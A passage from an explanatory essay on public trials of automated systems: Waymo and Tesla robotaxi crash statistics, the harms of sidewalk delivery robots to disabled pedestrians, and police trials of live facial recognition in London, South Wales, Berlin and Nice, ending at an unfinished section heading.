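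Other limits are harder to remove. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo has shown that its cars do better than the average driver, an easier standard than a sober, attentive one. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day. The comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, because police records also leave out untouched vehicles. If a driver swerved around a stalled Waymo taxi and hit someone else, the comparison would not include the crash, nor would it include a delayed ambulance or an illegally passed school bus.

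Waymo did most of this research itself. The underlying papers are peer-reviewed, and Waymo publishes its miles and crash lists so that others can repeat the calculations. The insurer Swiss Re led an earlier study of insurance claims, but three of the study's six authors also wrote papers on Waymo's own crash comparison. According to Quartz (2026), outside analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

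Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Any fatal crashes are included in its three serious ones. If none was fatal, the record would be barely enough to rule out a death rate above the national average. If each killed one person, the record would not be enough to rule out a rate more than twice that average. If Waymo's cars also turn out to have an 80% lower death rate, about half a billion miles should be enough to show it, and the fleet would reach that distance in 2027 at its present pace.

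Even then, the national death rate is an awkward standard. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. The national death rate is calculated the first way. Counting every death in a crash involving a Waymo car against the company uses the second way, which gives a higher rate for the same driving. The 272 million miles are therefore a stricter requirement than matching human drivers.

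### Stopped cars and sudden braking

On November 16, 2026, two Waymo taxis were stopped at a Phoenix intersection when an oncoming car hit one of them at speed. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* relays Waymo's account that the impact pushed that taxi into the other, and that it also struck the vehicle behind. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. A local station reported that this person was the driver of the oncoming car. Police were still investigating but said speed may have contributed. Wong's (2026) headline, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the Waymo cars were at fault.

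This crash may affect Waymo's statistics more than almost any other. Waymo counts vehicles rather than crashes, regardless of fault. If the police classify the worst injury as incapacitating, two stationary cars could add two to a total that stood at three in June.

Counting this way is fair when comparing rates, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were waiting at a light when somebody hit them. It also means Waymo doesn't have to judge its own fault, which it would have an incentive to understate. But a crash being in the count doesn't show that the software made a mistake. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A list of deaths involving Waymo would include his.

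Legal fault can also hide a car's contribution to a crash. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that police cited a human driver for following too closely after the driver hit a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian. The driver behind is usually responsible for keeping enough distance, but a car that brakes more often or harder than other drivers expect will still get hit more often.

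Waymo has improved least on human drivers in front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) reports that the other driver fled in 43 of 88 crashes over four years. Experts suggested confusion and sudden braking as possible causes, while Waymo disputes that its cars are more prone to such crashes. Nobody can settle this from the totals, because a rear-end collision can result from unusual braking or from an ordinary stop in front of a driver looking at a phone.

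### What the federal reports contain

Outsiders can discuss these crashes in detail because NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems. Waymo says even contact that causes minor damage can count. Most human drivers never tell the police about a scratched bumper, so raw totals from these reports make automated cars look worse than human drivers.

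A full crash report can show what happened. The one reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. An SUV approached from behind at high speed, crossed two lanes and hit the car's right rear corner. The report includes the SUV driver's serious injuries and confirms that Waymo's software was in control. It omits only the exact date and the street names. With these details, a reader can tell that better software would probably not have helped.

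Tesla, by contrast, blacked out so much of its early taxi reports that readers learned almost nothing about how most crashes happened or how serious they were, according to TechSpot. Crash reports may contain legitimate trade secrets, but whether a car was moving should not count as one.

### Tesla's customers as testers

Waymo employed safety drivers before it ran its cars without them. In 2020 Tesla began letting selected customers use unfinished driving software, labelled "beta", on public roads. It later renamed the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The software steers, accelerates and brakes, while the owner must watch the road and be ready to take over.

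The owners do roughly the job that Rafaela Vasquez had at Uber, but they pay for the software instead of receiving a wage. Uber could in principle train its drivers, limit their shifts and put a colleague beside them, whereas Tesla's customers drive wherever and for as long as they like. Unlike a passenger, who can ask what the car is doing, a cyclist in the next lane has no way to find out that unfinished software is steering.

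Tesla says that cars using the software have about one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, counts 414 crashes with airbag deployments off the highway and 536 on it in the first nine months of 2026. Motorhead says these numbers rose by 186% and 160% in a year, faster than the miles driven.

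Neither figure measures how the software would perform without a driver. A crash rate for supervised software reflects both the software and its driver, so bad software can have a low crash rate if its drivers are alert. Customers also choose when to switch it on, and many may drive themselves where it does badly. Motorhead notes that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the miles between two of Tesla's reports. That change alone can worsen an average over all roads, so both sides would need crash rates for similar roads.

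### Tesla's taxis in Austin

In June 2025, Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor. It reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the taxis had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one crash every 57,000 miles.

According to Tesla's safety reports, the average American driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would mean three or four crashes over the distance Tesla's taxis drove. An NHTSA figure of one crash every 500,000 miles would mean 1.6 crashes, and Fortune used it to conclude that the taxis crashed eight times as often as human drivers.

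Fourteen crashes are enough for a rough estimate. The 95% interval runs from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap with either human figure. But "eight times" is too precise. The mileage is extrapolated from paid trips, and any miles driven between passengers would lower the crash rate. If the NHTSA figure leaves out the 60% of minor crashes that people do not report, the number of crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance rises from 1.6 to four. The first nine crashes, listed in Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, also include one with an animal at 27 mph and one while backing up at 6 mph.

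Tesla's early taxis probably had more minor crashes than human drivers would have had, even with someone on board to intervene, but it is uncertain whether they were more dangerous. Waymo's first million driverless miles included two collisions of the kind people would report to the police. Tesla's count of 14 covers a much broader range of crashes, which readers could have sorted in the same way if they had been given full descriptions.

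### The Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal vehicle standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, and NHTSA investigates when a certified car appears not to comply.

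Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless taxis in Austin, and the other four involved versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa. In three of the incidents, a Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 mph, another car rear-ended a Cybercab, and a Cybercab drove across a sidewalk and off the curb at 3 mph. In Florida, a Cybercab was going 53 mph when it collided with another car, and Tesla listed the injuries as unknown.

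News accounts disagree about the crashes that injured people. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that sent someone to hospital with a minor injury. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* places both injury crashes in high-speed tests with a human supervisor. So it is unclear whether a driverless Cybercab has injured anyone.

Eight crashes do not give a crash rate without the number of miles driven. The driverless Cybercabs had four crashes, so their crash rate would match Tesla's figure for human drivers if they had covered 916,000 miles, but would be about nine times as high if they had covered 100,000. Even if the distance were known, the top of the 95% interval for a rate based on four crashes would be more than nine times the bottom. The list does show that the cars can mishandle a curb or a pothole, which is useful to engineers.

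Tesla's remote operators can drive its taxis, whereas Waymo's remote staff answer questions while the car drives itself. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counted five Tesla crashes by October that happened while a remote operator was driving, and noted that every remote takeover in the federal data had ended in a collision. Companies file these reports only after crashes, so the data leave out any takeovers that ended safely. The five crashes show that remote driving can fail, but Tesla would have to publish the number of takeovers before anyone could tell how often it does.

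### When a company calls a trial a product

Tesla sells its supervised software and charges for its taxi rides, and Waymo runs a commercial service. But even when a company charges for a system, the public is still taking part in a field test if nobody has shown that the system is safe.

By that standard, Waymo's service is partly past the testing stage. Its record shows that it has fewer injury crashes than average drivers on city streets in its main markets. The record does not show this for freeways or for deaths, and every major software release brings back some doubt about whether the service is safe. The Cybercab has no public record long enough to show that it is safe on any road.

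When a company calls a trial a product, people ask about the price and the waiting time, as customers do. If the company acknowledged that it was running an experiment, they would ask about its purpose, how many people it exposed, and what result would make the company stop. Tesla reports crashes because a federal order requires it to, but it has not announced a number of crashes that would end the Cybercab trial.

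Tesla's customers could at least tell from the label "Beta" that the software was unfinished, whereas "Supervised" describes their duty more than the state of the software. People outside the car did not get the "Beta" warning. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* that a Cybercab lost its whole driver-side door panel in October 2026 in Philadelphia, where Tesla has no permit to run robotaxis. Nobody has established who was at fault. People driving nearby had no reason to think a test was under way, since Tesla was not offering taxi rides in their city.

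## Delivery robots on sidewalks

On October 21, 2019, Emily Ackerman was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street on the University of Pittsburgh campus, in her power wheelchair. A knee-high delivery robot stood on the ramp up to the sidewalk and did not move as the walk signal ran out. In an account excerpted on the website of NCDJ, a disability journalism centre, Ackerman recalls sitting in the street as the traffic light turned green. She forced her wheelchair up the curb beside the ramp. The deafblind lawyer Haben Girma (2020) quotes her as saying that this move "causes a painful jolt and could leave me stuck halfway up".

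The robot belonged to Starship Technologies, which was making test trips before opening a food delivery service on campus. Ackerman's essay *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (RealClearPolicy, 2019) mentions that over the summer the robots had usually had a human handler several feet behind them. By October they were travelling alone. A handler could have moved the robot off the ramp in seconds. By removing the handlers, Starship gave up a safeguard, much as Uber did when it removed the second person from its test cars.

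The university paused the tests less than two hours after Ackerman described the incident on Twitter, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Starship apologised and blamed a mapping error for the robot waiting on the ramp instead of behind it. It corrected the map for that intersection and began to review the others. The company also cited "positive and thorough" testing with disability organisations, including Guide Dogs and Disability Rights UK, but those tests could hardly have revealed a wrong waiting point on a map of Pittsburgh.

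The mapping error doesn't explain everything. Earlier that day, a robot in the middle of a sidewalk had blocked another wheelchair user, Heather Tomko. The Spoon reports that a third, Alisa Grishman, had a similar experience that month. Ackerman doubted that a robot could wait anywhere at a crossing without blocking wheelchair users. Starship changed its software, the university resumed the tests, and the service was operational by January 2020, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

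### How a slow, light machine can hurt someone

*Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, two of the largest operators in the United States, told CBS News their robots cannot exceed 5 mph. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so a 150-pound robot at that speed has about 1/670 of the energy of a 4,000-pound car at 25 mph, and is very unlikely to kill anyone by hitting them. But Ackerman was in danger because the robot kept her in the way of cars. A risk assessment for a sidewalk robot therefore has to cover what people do to get around it and what else is moving nearby.

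People can also trip over a robot. Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he needed stitches after he turned a corner near his Chicago apartment, stumbled over one and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag.

A robot usually stops when its software cannot handle a situation, which works well for pedestrians who can walk around it. In West Hollywood on September 12, 2025, a Serve robot repeatedly got in the way of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. As he accelerated to get past, the robot stopped and he crashed into it. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), some of the millions who watched his video accused him of staging the collision, but Serve's explanation supports his account. The company found that the system for predicting pedestrians' movements and yielding to them had impeded him, and that the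 full stop was the robot's "fail-safe state". Serve reported no broken part, so this looks like another functional insufficiency.

A stopped robot can also block vehicles. Around the time of Chaney's collision, a bystander filmed a Serve robot blocking a fire truck in Hollywood. In Miami on January 15, 2026, a Coco robot stood on a railway line for about 15 minutes before a passenger train destroyed it. Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026), and nobody was reported hurt. A witness quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026) said that a delivery worker had called the company to report the robot's location. Fifteen minutes might have been enough to warn the railway or move the robot off the track, but only if somebody had prepared for such a call. Two weeks after the collision, Congressman Jimmy Patronis (2026) asked the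 NTSB whether such a collision had to be reported.

### Chicago's trial

Chicago approved a pilot programme for delivery robots in September 2022, as the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022) announced. Coco's robots appeared in late 2024, and Serve launched 50 more in September 2025. By May 2026 the two companies had about 100 robots there, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026).

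On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco robot did the same elsewhere. Nobody was hurt. Serve's chief executive said that three sensors had failed at once, although the company uses several so that one can catch what another misses. If each sensor misses a pane of glass once in 100 times and they fail independently, all three miss it once in a million times. If clean glass in dull light makes all three fail together, they miss it about once in 100 times. Vijay Kumar, the University of Pennsylvania's dean of engineering, points out that winter dirt and snow make glass easier to detect. A robot could therefore pass a shelter safely all winter and hit it after the first spring rain.

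Coco's robot crashed partly because its sensors had trouble with the glass and partly because a remote operator chose to go through the shelter to get around a post. Coco has since told its operators never to do this, and Serve has made its robots slow down near shelters.

Counts of delivery robot incidents in Chicago vary widely by source. The companies reported only a handful of safety incidents for 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk, according to *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a Chicago Tribune article republished by Government Technology. Josh Robertson, a resident who started a petition to pause the pilot, had collected more than 1,000 incident reports and 4,300 signatures by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026).

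Robertson's form attracts people who already object to the robots, and its entries are not a verified count. The two figures also measure different things, because the permit requires companies to report injuries, whereas the most common complaint on the form is obstruction. A wheelchair user who turns back because a robot is in the way would not appear in an injury report. Injuries can also be disputed. The Tribune describes a man, possibly Jonas, who said he needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot. Serve's representative said the man "simply walked away" without visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him.

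Robots from one fleet can also fail together, as Waymo's taxis did. On August 31, 2026, several Coco robots leaving their station rerouted at the same time and clogged a sidewalk. The company blamed a deployment error and apologised, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

### People who cannot step aside

Someone on foot can usually step off the curb to let a delivery robot pass. A wheelchair user often can't, and the robot tends to be in their way because both need ramps and smooth, wide pavement. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) reports that the robots face similar difficulties on the sidewalk to people with mobility disabilities, and can become another obstacle for them.

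Blind pedestrians first have to find out what is in front of them. Girma, walking with her guide dog, hoped that a robot would detect them and move away. It didn't move, and the dog, which had not been trained to deal with robots, sat down. Fortune (2026) reports that Coco now sends data about obstacles its robots encounter to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. This could help someone avoid a fallen scooter, but it doesn't make the robots move out of a pedestrian's way.

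There is less evidence about the very young and the very old. Policy Options reports particular concern in Canada about older adults, who can fall when they sidestep a robot in a hurry. A toddler is barely taller than some of these robots and may walk straight towards one.

A trial can easily miss these differences. Suppose that robots block a ramp in front of 1,000 people and nobody gets hurt. By the 3/n rule, this rules out an average injury rate above 0.3%. If one person in 200 uses a wheelchair, however, only five of the 1,000 did. Five safe encounters cannot rule out a 45% chance of injury, because

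(1 − 0.45)^5 ≈ 0.05.

The trial would be even less informative if wheelchair users had started avoiding the street.

### The work of passers-by

Researchers who have followed robots in public find that people often prevent collisions by getting out of the way. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul, walking alongside delivery robots during their operating hours and interviewing people nearby. People consistently gave way, while the robots rarely moved aside and instead sounded a car horn or played the polite request in the paper's title. At the busier site, near-collisions were frequent because many pedestrians were on their phones and did not look down. A company employee also watched the robots there from a distance. The paper mainly introduces a research method, so its findings are partial. However, the robots had been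 running at both sites for over a year, so novelty probably does not explain the findings.

*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) is a study of six hours of video of two cleaning robots at a large European airport. In one clip, a robot stops in front of a mother and child. They wait, then start to walk around it, and the robot sets off into their new path. The mother has to pull the child along to get past in time. The researchers use the term "halting problem" for people's inability to tell whether a stopped robot is yielding or stuck. In another clip, people queuing at a café move apart to let a robot through, but it wiggles, turns and goes around them. The study shows that a robot can avoid touching anyone and still make people stop, hurry or lose their place. It does not show how common such troubles are, because the researchers chose clips that showed them clearly.

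Some passers-by help the robots. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) reports that during 15.5 hours of observation on a university campus, people stepped in 29 times to help a robot that was uncertain what to do, or about once every half hour. Brown and colleagues cite research from Tallinn, where people freed delivery robots stuck in the snow, partly because the machines looked cute. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* notes the ethical objection that these people were working for a delivery company without pay.

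Help from passers-by can also distort the results of a trial. Suppose a robot gets stuck on one trip in 20, and passers-by free it four times out of five. The company records one failed trip in 100. If the novelty wears off and people help only half the time, failures rise to one in 40, even though the robot performs as well as before. Stepping aside is even harder to detect, because a robot that forces ten people off its path can record ten uneventful encounters. Passers-by are doing part of a safety driver's job, but nobody trained or asked them to do it. A company could correct for the distortion by recording who gave way and who freed the robot, as well as whether the delivery arrived.

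### Consent on a busy sidewalk

Brown and colleagues had written permission from the airport and consent from the cleaning staff who guided them. They did not ask the many hundreds of passers-by for consent, because they considered this impractical. Instead, they wore signs with a camera symbol, kept their cameras visible and blurred faces afterwards. Their university and country did not require an ethics board to approve such research.

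*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that ran two robotic trash barrels in New York plazas for 20 hours. Hidden researchers steered the robots, while people assumed they were autonomous. The team asked people who interacted with the robots for consent afterwards, since asking beforehand could have changed how they behaved, but did not ask passers-by. It also obtained insurance against damage and written permission from the organisations managing the plazas. The motors ran only while an operator held down a button, and they shut off after a second without a signal.

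Researchers can ask people afterwards for consent to use a recording, but by then any collision has already happened. This matters little when the risk is small, as Bu and colleagues judged theirs to be. Still, when they moved to a triangular traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle, people complained that the robots put them at risk. The new layout had changed who was exposed to the robots and how much room they had.

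Commercial operators give passers-by even less of a choice. Customers can decline robot delivery in the app, and a Serve official defended the service as "not a mandate", according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*. Pedestrians on the same sidewalk have no such option. They also appear in the companies' data. CBS News reports that each Coco robot has five cameras recording constantly, and that Coco uses the video to develop autonomous navigation software.

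Cities rely on permits, speed limits and complaints instead of individual consent. Chicago's pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts, and in December 2025 the city added a category for robots to its 311 complaints service. Avride's robots in Philadelphia carry a phone number and a QR code, but a blind pedestrian may not be able to find either.

In April 2026, one of Avride's 150-pound delivery robots bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind, leaving her with a scratch. She made about ten calls to find out who was responsible, but the officials she called did not direct her to Pennsylvania's transport department. Avride reported the incident within 24 hours, as the state requires, and it was the first such incident officially reported there. NHTSA does not count sidewalk robots as motor vehicles, so outsiders have no equivalent of its driverless-car crash reports to compare cities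 with.

Consultation gives residents a collective say. Daniel La Spata, a member of Chicago's city council, held a meeting and ran a survey in his ward, then refused to approve any expansion beyond the areas where robots already ran, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). Briefly's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* reports that roughly 500 people responded, nearly 83% of them strongly opposed to expansion. But people with strong views are more likely to answer such a survey, and a majority could also vote for robots that a few wheelchair users cannot get past.

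Toronto banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021. In Vancouver, Councillor Maloney (2026), in *Restoring Vancouver’s Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City*, proposed in November that the city abandon its robot delivery pilot, citing accessibility barriers, lost jobs and the privatisation of public space. Serve's chief executive argues that robots make cities safer because each delivery replaces a car trip. This argument does not apply to orders that a courier would have delivered by bicycle or the customer would have collected on foot.

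Chaney asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. The council could pay disabled people to test each new route while every robot still had a handler. These testers could agree to the risk in advance. A wheelchair user testing the crossing at Forbes Avenue would probably have found the blocked ramp before Ackerman did.

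## Police trials of live facial recognition, 2016–2020

Between 2016 and 2020, police in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice tested *live facial recognition*, software that looks for particular people in a passing crowd. People can walk past a police camera without learning that it has scanned their faces. Such a test can harm someone without a physical accident, for example if officers stop the wrong person.

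### From a passing face to a police stop

The police first compile a *watchlist*, a set of photographs of people they want to find. The software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face, and does the same for every face that passes the camera. It then scores how closely each passing face resembles those on the watchlist. If a score exceeds the *match threshold*, officers receive an alert and decide whether to stop the person.

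Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more people on the watchlist. A longer watchlist produces more false alerts because each passer-by has more chances to look like somebody on it.

False alerts can easily outnumber correct ones, since hardly anyone in a crowd is wanted. Suppose that n people pass, w of them are on the watchlist, and the software recognises a share t of those w people and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else. The share of alerts that are correct is then

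wt/(wt + (n − w)f).

When the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, adopted live facial recognition in January 2020, it said the system recognised 70% of wanted people who passed the cameras and gave a false alert for one in 1,000 passers-by, according to Police Professional's *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*. At those rates, if five of 10,000 passers-by are wanted, the system produces on average 3.5 correct alerts and ten false ones, so 26% of alerts are correct. Suppose a higher match threshold halves the false alerts but lowers recognition to 60%. The share of correct alerts then rises to 38%, but the system misses an average of two of the five wanted people instead of 1.5.

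Police and critics can therefore quote very different error rates for the same operation. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one correct alert, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023). The software wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 passers-by, but seven of its eight alerts were wrong. The error rate per passer-by is what someone needs when deciding whether to walk past the camera, but an officer about to stop somebody needs the rate per alert.

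### Real suspects and volunteers

Yeung and Li compare four trials. The police in London and South Wales looked for people who were actually wanted, whereas those in Berlin and Nice looked for volunteers.

| | London | South Wales | Berlin | Nice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2016–2019 | 2017–2020 | August 2017 to July 2018 | Three days in February 2019 |
| Scale | Ten operations | 69 operations | One railway station | One carnival entrance, six cameras |
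| Watchlist | 42 to 2,401 people, mainly wanted by police or courts | Wanted people, suspects, vulnerable people and others of interest | 312 volunteers, later 201 | Volunteers, only eight of them for identity checks |
| Notice to the public | Signs and leaflets; nothing on the Met's website until July 2018 | Posters, leaflets and social media | Signs and floor stickers | Signs at the entrance |
| Ways to avoid the cameras | None in the first few trials | No consent sought from passers-by | A white area without scanning, next to the blue one | Staying out of the test area |
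| Reported result | 27 people engaged after alerts, ten correct matches, nine arrests | No measurable effect on crime | 80% success according to the government, 12% to 65.8% according to later research | "Success", according to the city |

The London trials covered the Notting Hill Carnival, a Remembrance Sunday ceremony and shopping streets, and also included a ferry port outside London, in Hull. In South Wales, police scanned crowds at football matches, concerts and a peaceful protest against the arms trade. Some of the force's watchlist photographs came from social media, and their poor quality reduced the system's performance.

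Berlin's police compared software from three manufacturers at Südkreuz station. Volunteers received a €25 gift card, and the few who passed the cameras most often won smartwatches. In Nice, the eight volunteers for identity checks included one in disguise and one whose photograph was 40 years old. These were sensible challenges, but even if the software had recognised all eight volunteers, the result would not have ruled out a failure rate of 31%, because software that fails that often would still recognise all eight about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.31)^8 ≈ 0.05).

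### What the London trials could not measure

In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) describe what happened after each alert. The Essex University researchers sat with officers in the control rooms during the last six London trials, which produced 42 alerts they could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 of these as not credible and sent colleagues after the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22, of whom the system had identified eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

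According to Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, the Met attacked these findings when they appeared. The Met had seen a draft and declined to respond. Thompson's description of the system as "81 per cent inaccurate" goes too far, because it counts as errors 20 alerts that nobody verified. Some of the people whom officers dismissed or lost track of may have been on the list. But the 14 wrongful stops are certain, and they happened after trained staff had compared the photographs. Human review, which was supposed to guard against the software's mistakes, was a weak safeguard.

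The trials also left no record of wanted people who walked past without causing an alert. London's ten correct matches would mean that the software missed about four others if it recognised 70% of the listed people who passed, and about 40 if it recognised only 20%. The number of arrests would be the same in both cases, so it could not show how accurate the system was.

The Met could partly measure how often the system missed people. Alongside the real watchlist, it kept a "blue list" of police officers, technical staff and others involved in the trial, who walked past the cameras so that it could monitor performance. Its 70% figure probably comes from them, since an archived BBC report on News Sniffer attributes the figure to the trials and nobody could have calculated it from real suspects alone. Yeung and Li's statement that London produced no data on misses is therefore too strong. Still,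 these volunteers were few, knew about the cameras and had no reason to hide from them.

The Met also changed several things at once, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed to the later matches and arrests. All eight correct matches that Fussey and Murray observed came from the last four trials, by which time the watchlist had grown from a few hundred people to about 2,000 or more. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, concluded in an evaluation for the Met that longer lists had helped to increase arrests. But the Met had also tightened its criteria for the list and installed better cameras before the last two trials, in Romford, where six of the eight matches occurred.

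Some trials did not match their purpose. Senior officers in Stratford told the researchers that homeless people committed much of the local crime that concerned them, yet the Met put its cameras at a shopping centre that few homeless people entered. It also stationed far more officers near the cameras than usual, so the number of arrests is a poor guide to what the same cameras would achieve on an ordinary day.

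### What volunteers made possible

In Berlin, each volunteer carried a transmitter that recorded when they passed the cameras, so the testers could count both the volunteers the software recognised and those it missed. A false alert had little effect on a passenger, because no officer was waiting to question them.

Good measurements did not guarantee a sound conclusion. The German interior ministry announced an accuracy of 80% without having defined success in advance. Research that Yeung and Li cite found rates between 12% and 65.8%. In January 2020 the ministry decided not to install the software in stations immediately.

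Volunteer trials also leave out police officers' decisions, which caused much of the trouble in London. Berlin's results could not show whether an officer would recognise a false alert, or how a wrongly accused person would react. In April 2019, after its ten public trials, the Met ran one with only volunteers on the watchlist, and its staff told Fussey and Murray that the lessons for policing were limited. This is a fair objection to relying on volunteers alone, but it does not explain why the Met tested on the public first. The London Policing Ethics Panel had argued in 2018 that the Met could have measured the software's basic error rates in simulated conditions with consenting participants.

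In 2022 the Met combined the two approaches. It sent 401 actors, extras and police cadets past the cameras during five real operations and told each to make ten passes. They were not on the real watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) evaluated the footage against its own watchlists. According to a Met statement quoted by Sims in a security magazine, the software recognised 89% of listed people and wrongly flagged one in 6,000 others. Yeung and Li write that this evaluation left out misses, but calculating the 89% figure requires counting them.

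The design still exposed passers-by to the police operation around the volunteers, but it produced recordings that engineers could reuse. In March 2026 the laboratory tested another company's software on the same footage, without any new scanning in the street.

### Harm without an accident

During one London trial, five plain-clothes officers stopped a 14-year-old black boy in school uniform who was walking with his mother. They led him by the wrists into a side street, where they found that the facial recognition alert was wrong. The boy was very distressed, but a safety report that counted only collisions and injuries would not include the incident.

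Better face matching would not have prevented every unjustified stop, because some followed correct matches. The Met compiled its watchlists by hand from several databases and could not keep them up to date. Officers sometimes stopped people over a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for a lesser one.

The scanning affected everyone else who passed, about 18,260 faces across the London trials by Yeung and Li's count. The Met could not feasibly have asked them all for consent. It could have consulted people in the area beforehand, but its "community impact assessments" used police statistics and intelligence and did not include residents' views on the technology. In a survey of 1,092 Londoners, published by the ethics panel after the trials, 57% considered police use acceptable, but fewer than half of those under 40 did. Majority support is a reason for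 a city to allow a trial, but it does not mean that each person scanned has consented.

Avoiding the cameras could also attract the police, so passers-by could not freely refuse to take part. In research, turning away counts as declining, but a police officer may wonder what the person is hiding. Officers at Stratford had been told that turning back was not suspicious in itself, yet some treated it as grounds for attention. In Romford, police stopped a man who had covered his face and fined him for disorderly behaviour.

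Some officers also saw people avoiding the cameras as proof that the cameras were disrupting crime. On that view, hardly any result could have counted as a failure, because the trial succeeded whether officers arrested a suspect who walked past or people stayed away.

### What the court decided in Bridges

Edward Bridges, a privacy campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over two deployments of live facial recognition in Cardiff and its continuing use of the technology. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019. The Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds of appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

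| Question | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Did clear enough rules limit the interference with privacy? | No. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. |
| Was the interference in the two deployments proportionate? | Yes. The High Court had made no error on this point. |
| Was the force's data protection impact assessment, its advance study of the risks to people's rights, adequate? | No. It wrongly assumed that the trials did not infringe the right to privacy. |
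| Should the High Court have ruled on the force's data protection policy document? | No. |
| Had the force met its duty to consider equality? | No. It had not taken reasonable steps to check the software for racial or sex bias. |

The court held that the police had a duty to find out whether the software was biased, but made no finding that it was. The police could not simply rely on the manufacturer's assurance that the training data were diverse. The manufacturer kept those data secret, so the force could not check the claim. Under this part of the ruling, ignorance about a system is itself a legal failing, even if nobody has proved that the system caused harm.

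The judges accepted that the police's ordinary common law powers could support the use of live facial recognition if clear enough rules controlled it, and they did not ban it. They did not decide whether police could lawfully put every type of image or suspect on a watchlist, because Bridges had not been on one. The case was both the first successful legal challenge to the technology, as Tomlinson describes it in *Case Law* (2020), and a narrow victory, as Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) treats it.

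On proportionality, the court considered the effect on Bridges negligible, and held that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because many other people experience it too. For a driverless car, by contrast, greater exposure means more expected harm. The court's reasoning is plausible for a scan that causes no alert and leaves no lasting record. It is less plausible for wrongful stops, because ten times as many scans would lead to about ten times as many wrongful stops.

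### When a trial with real suspects is justified

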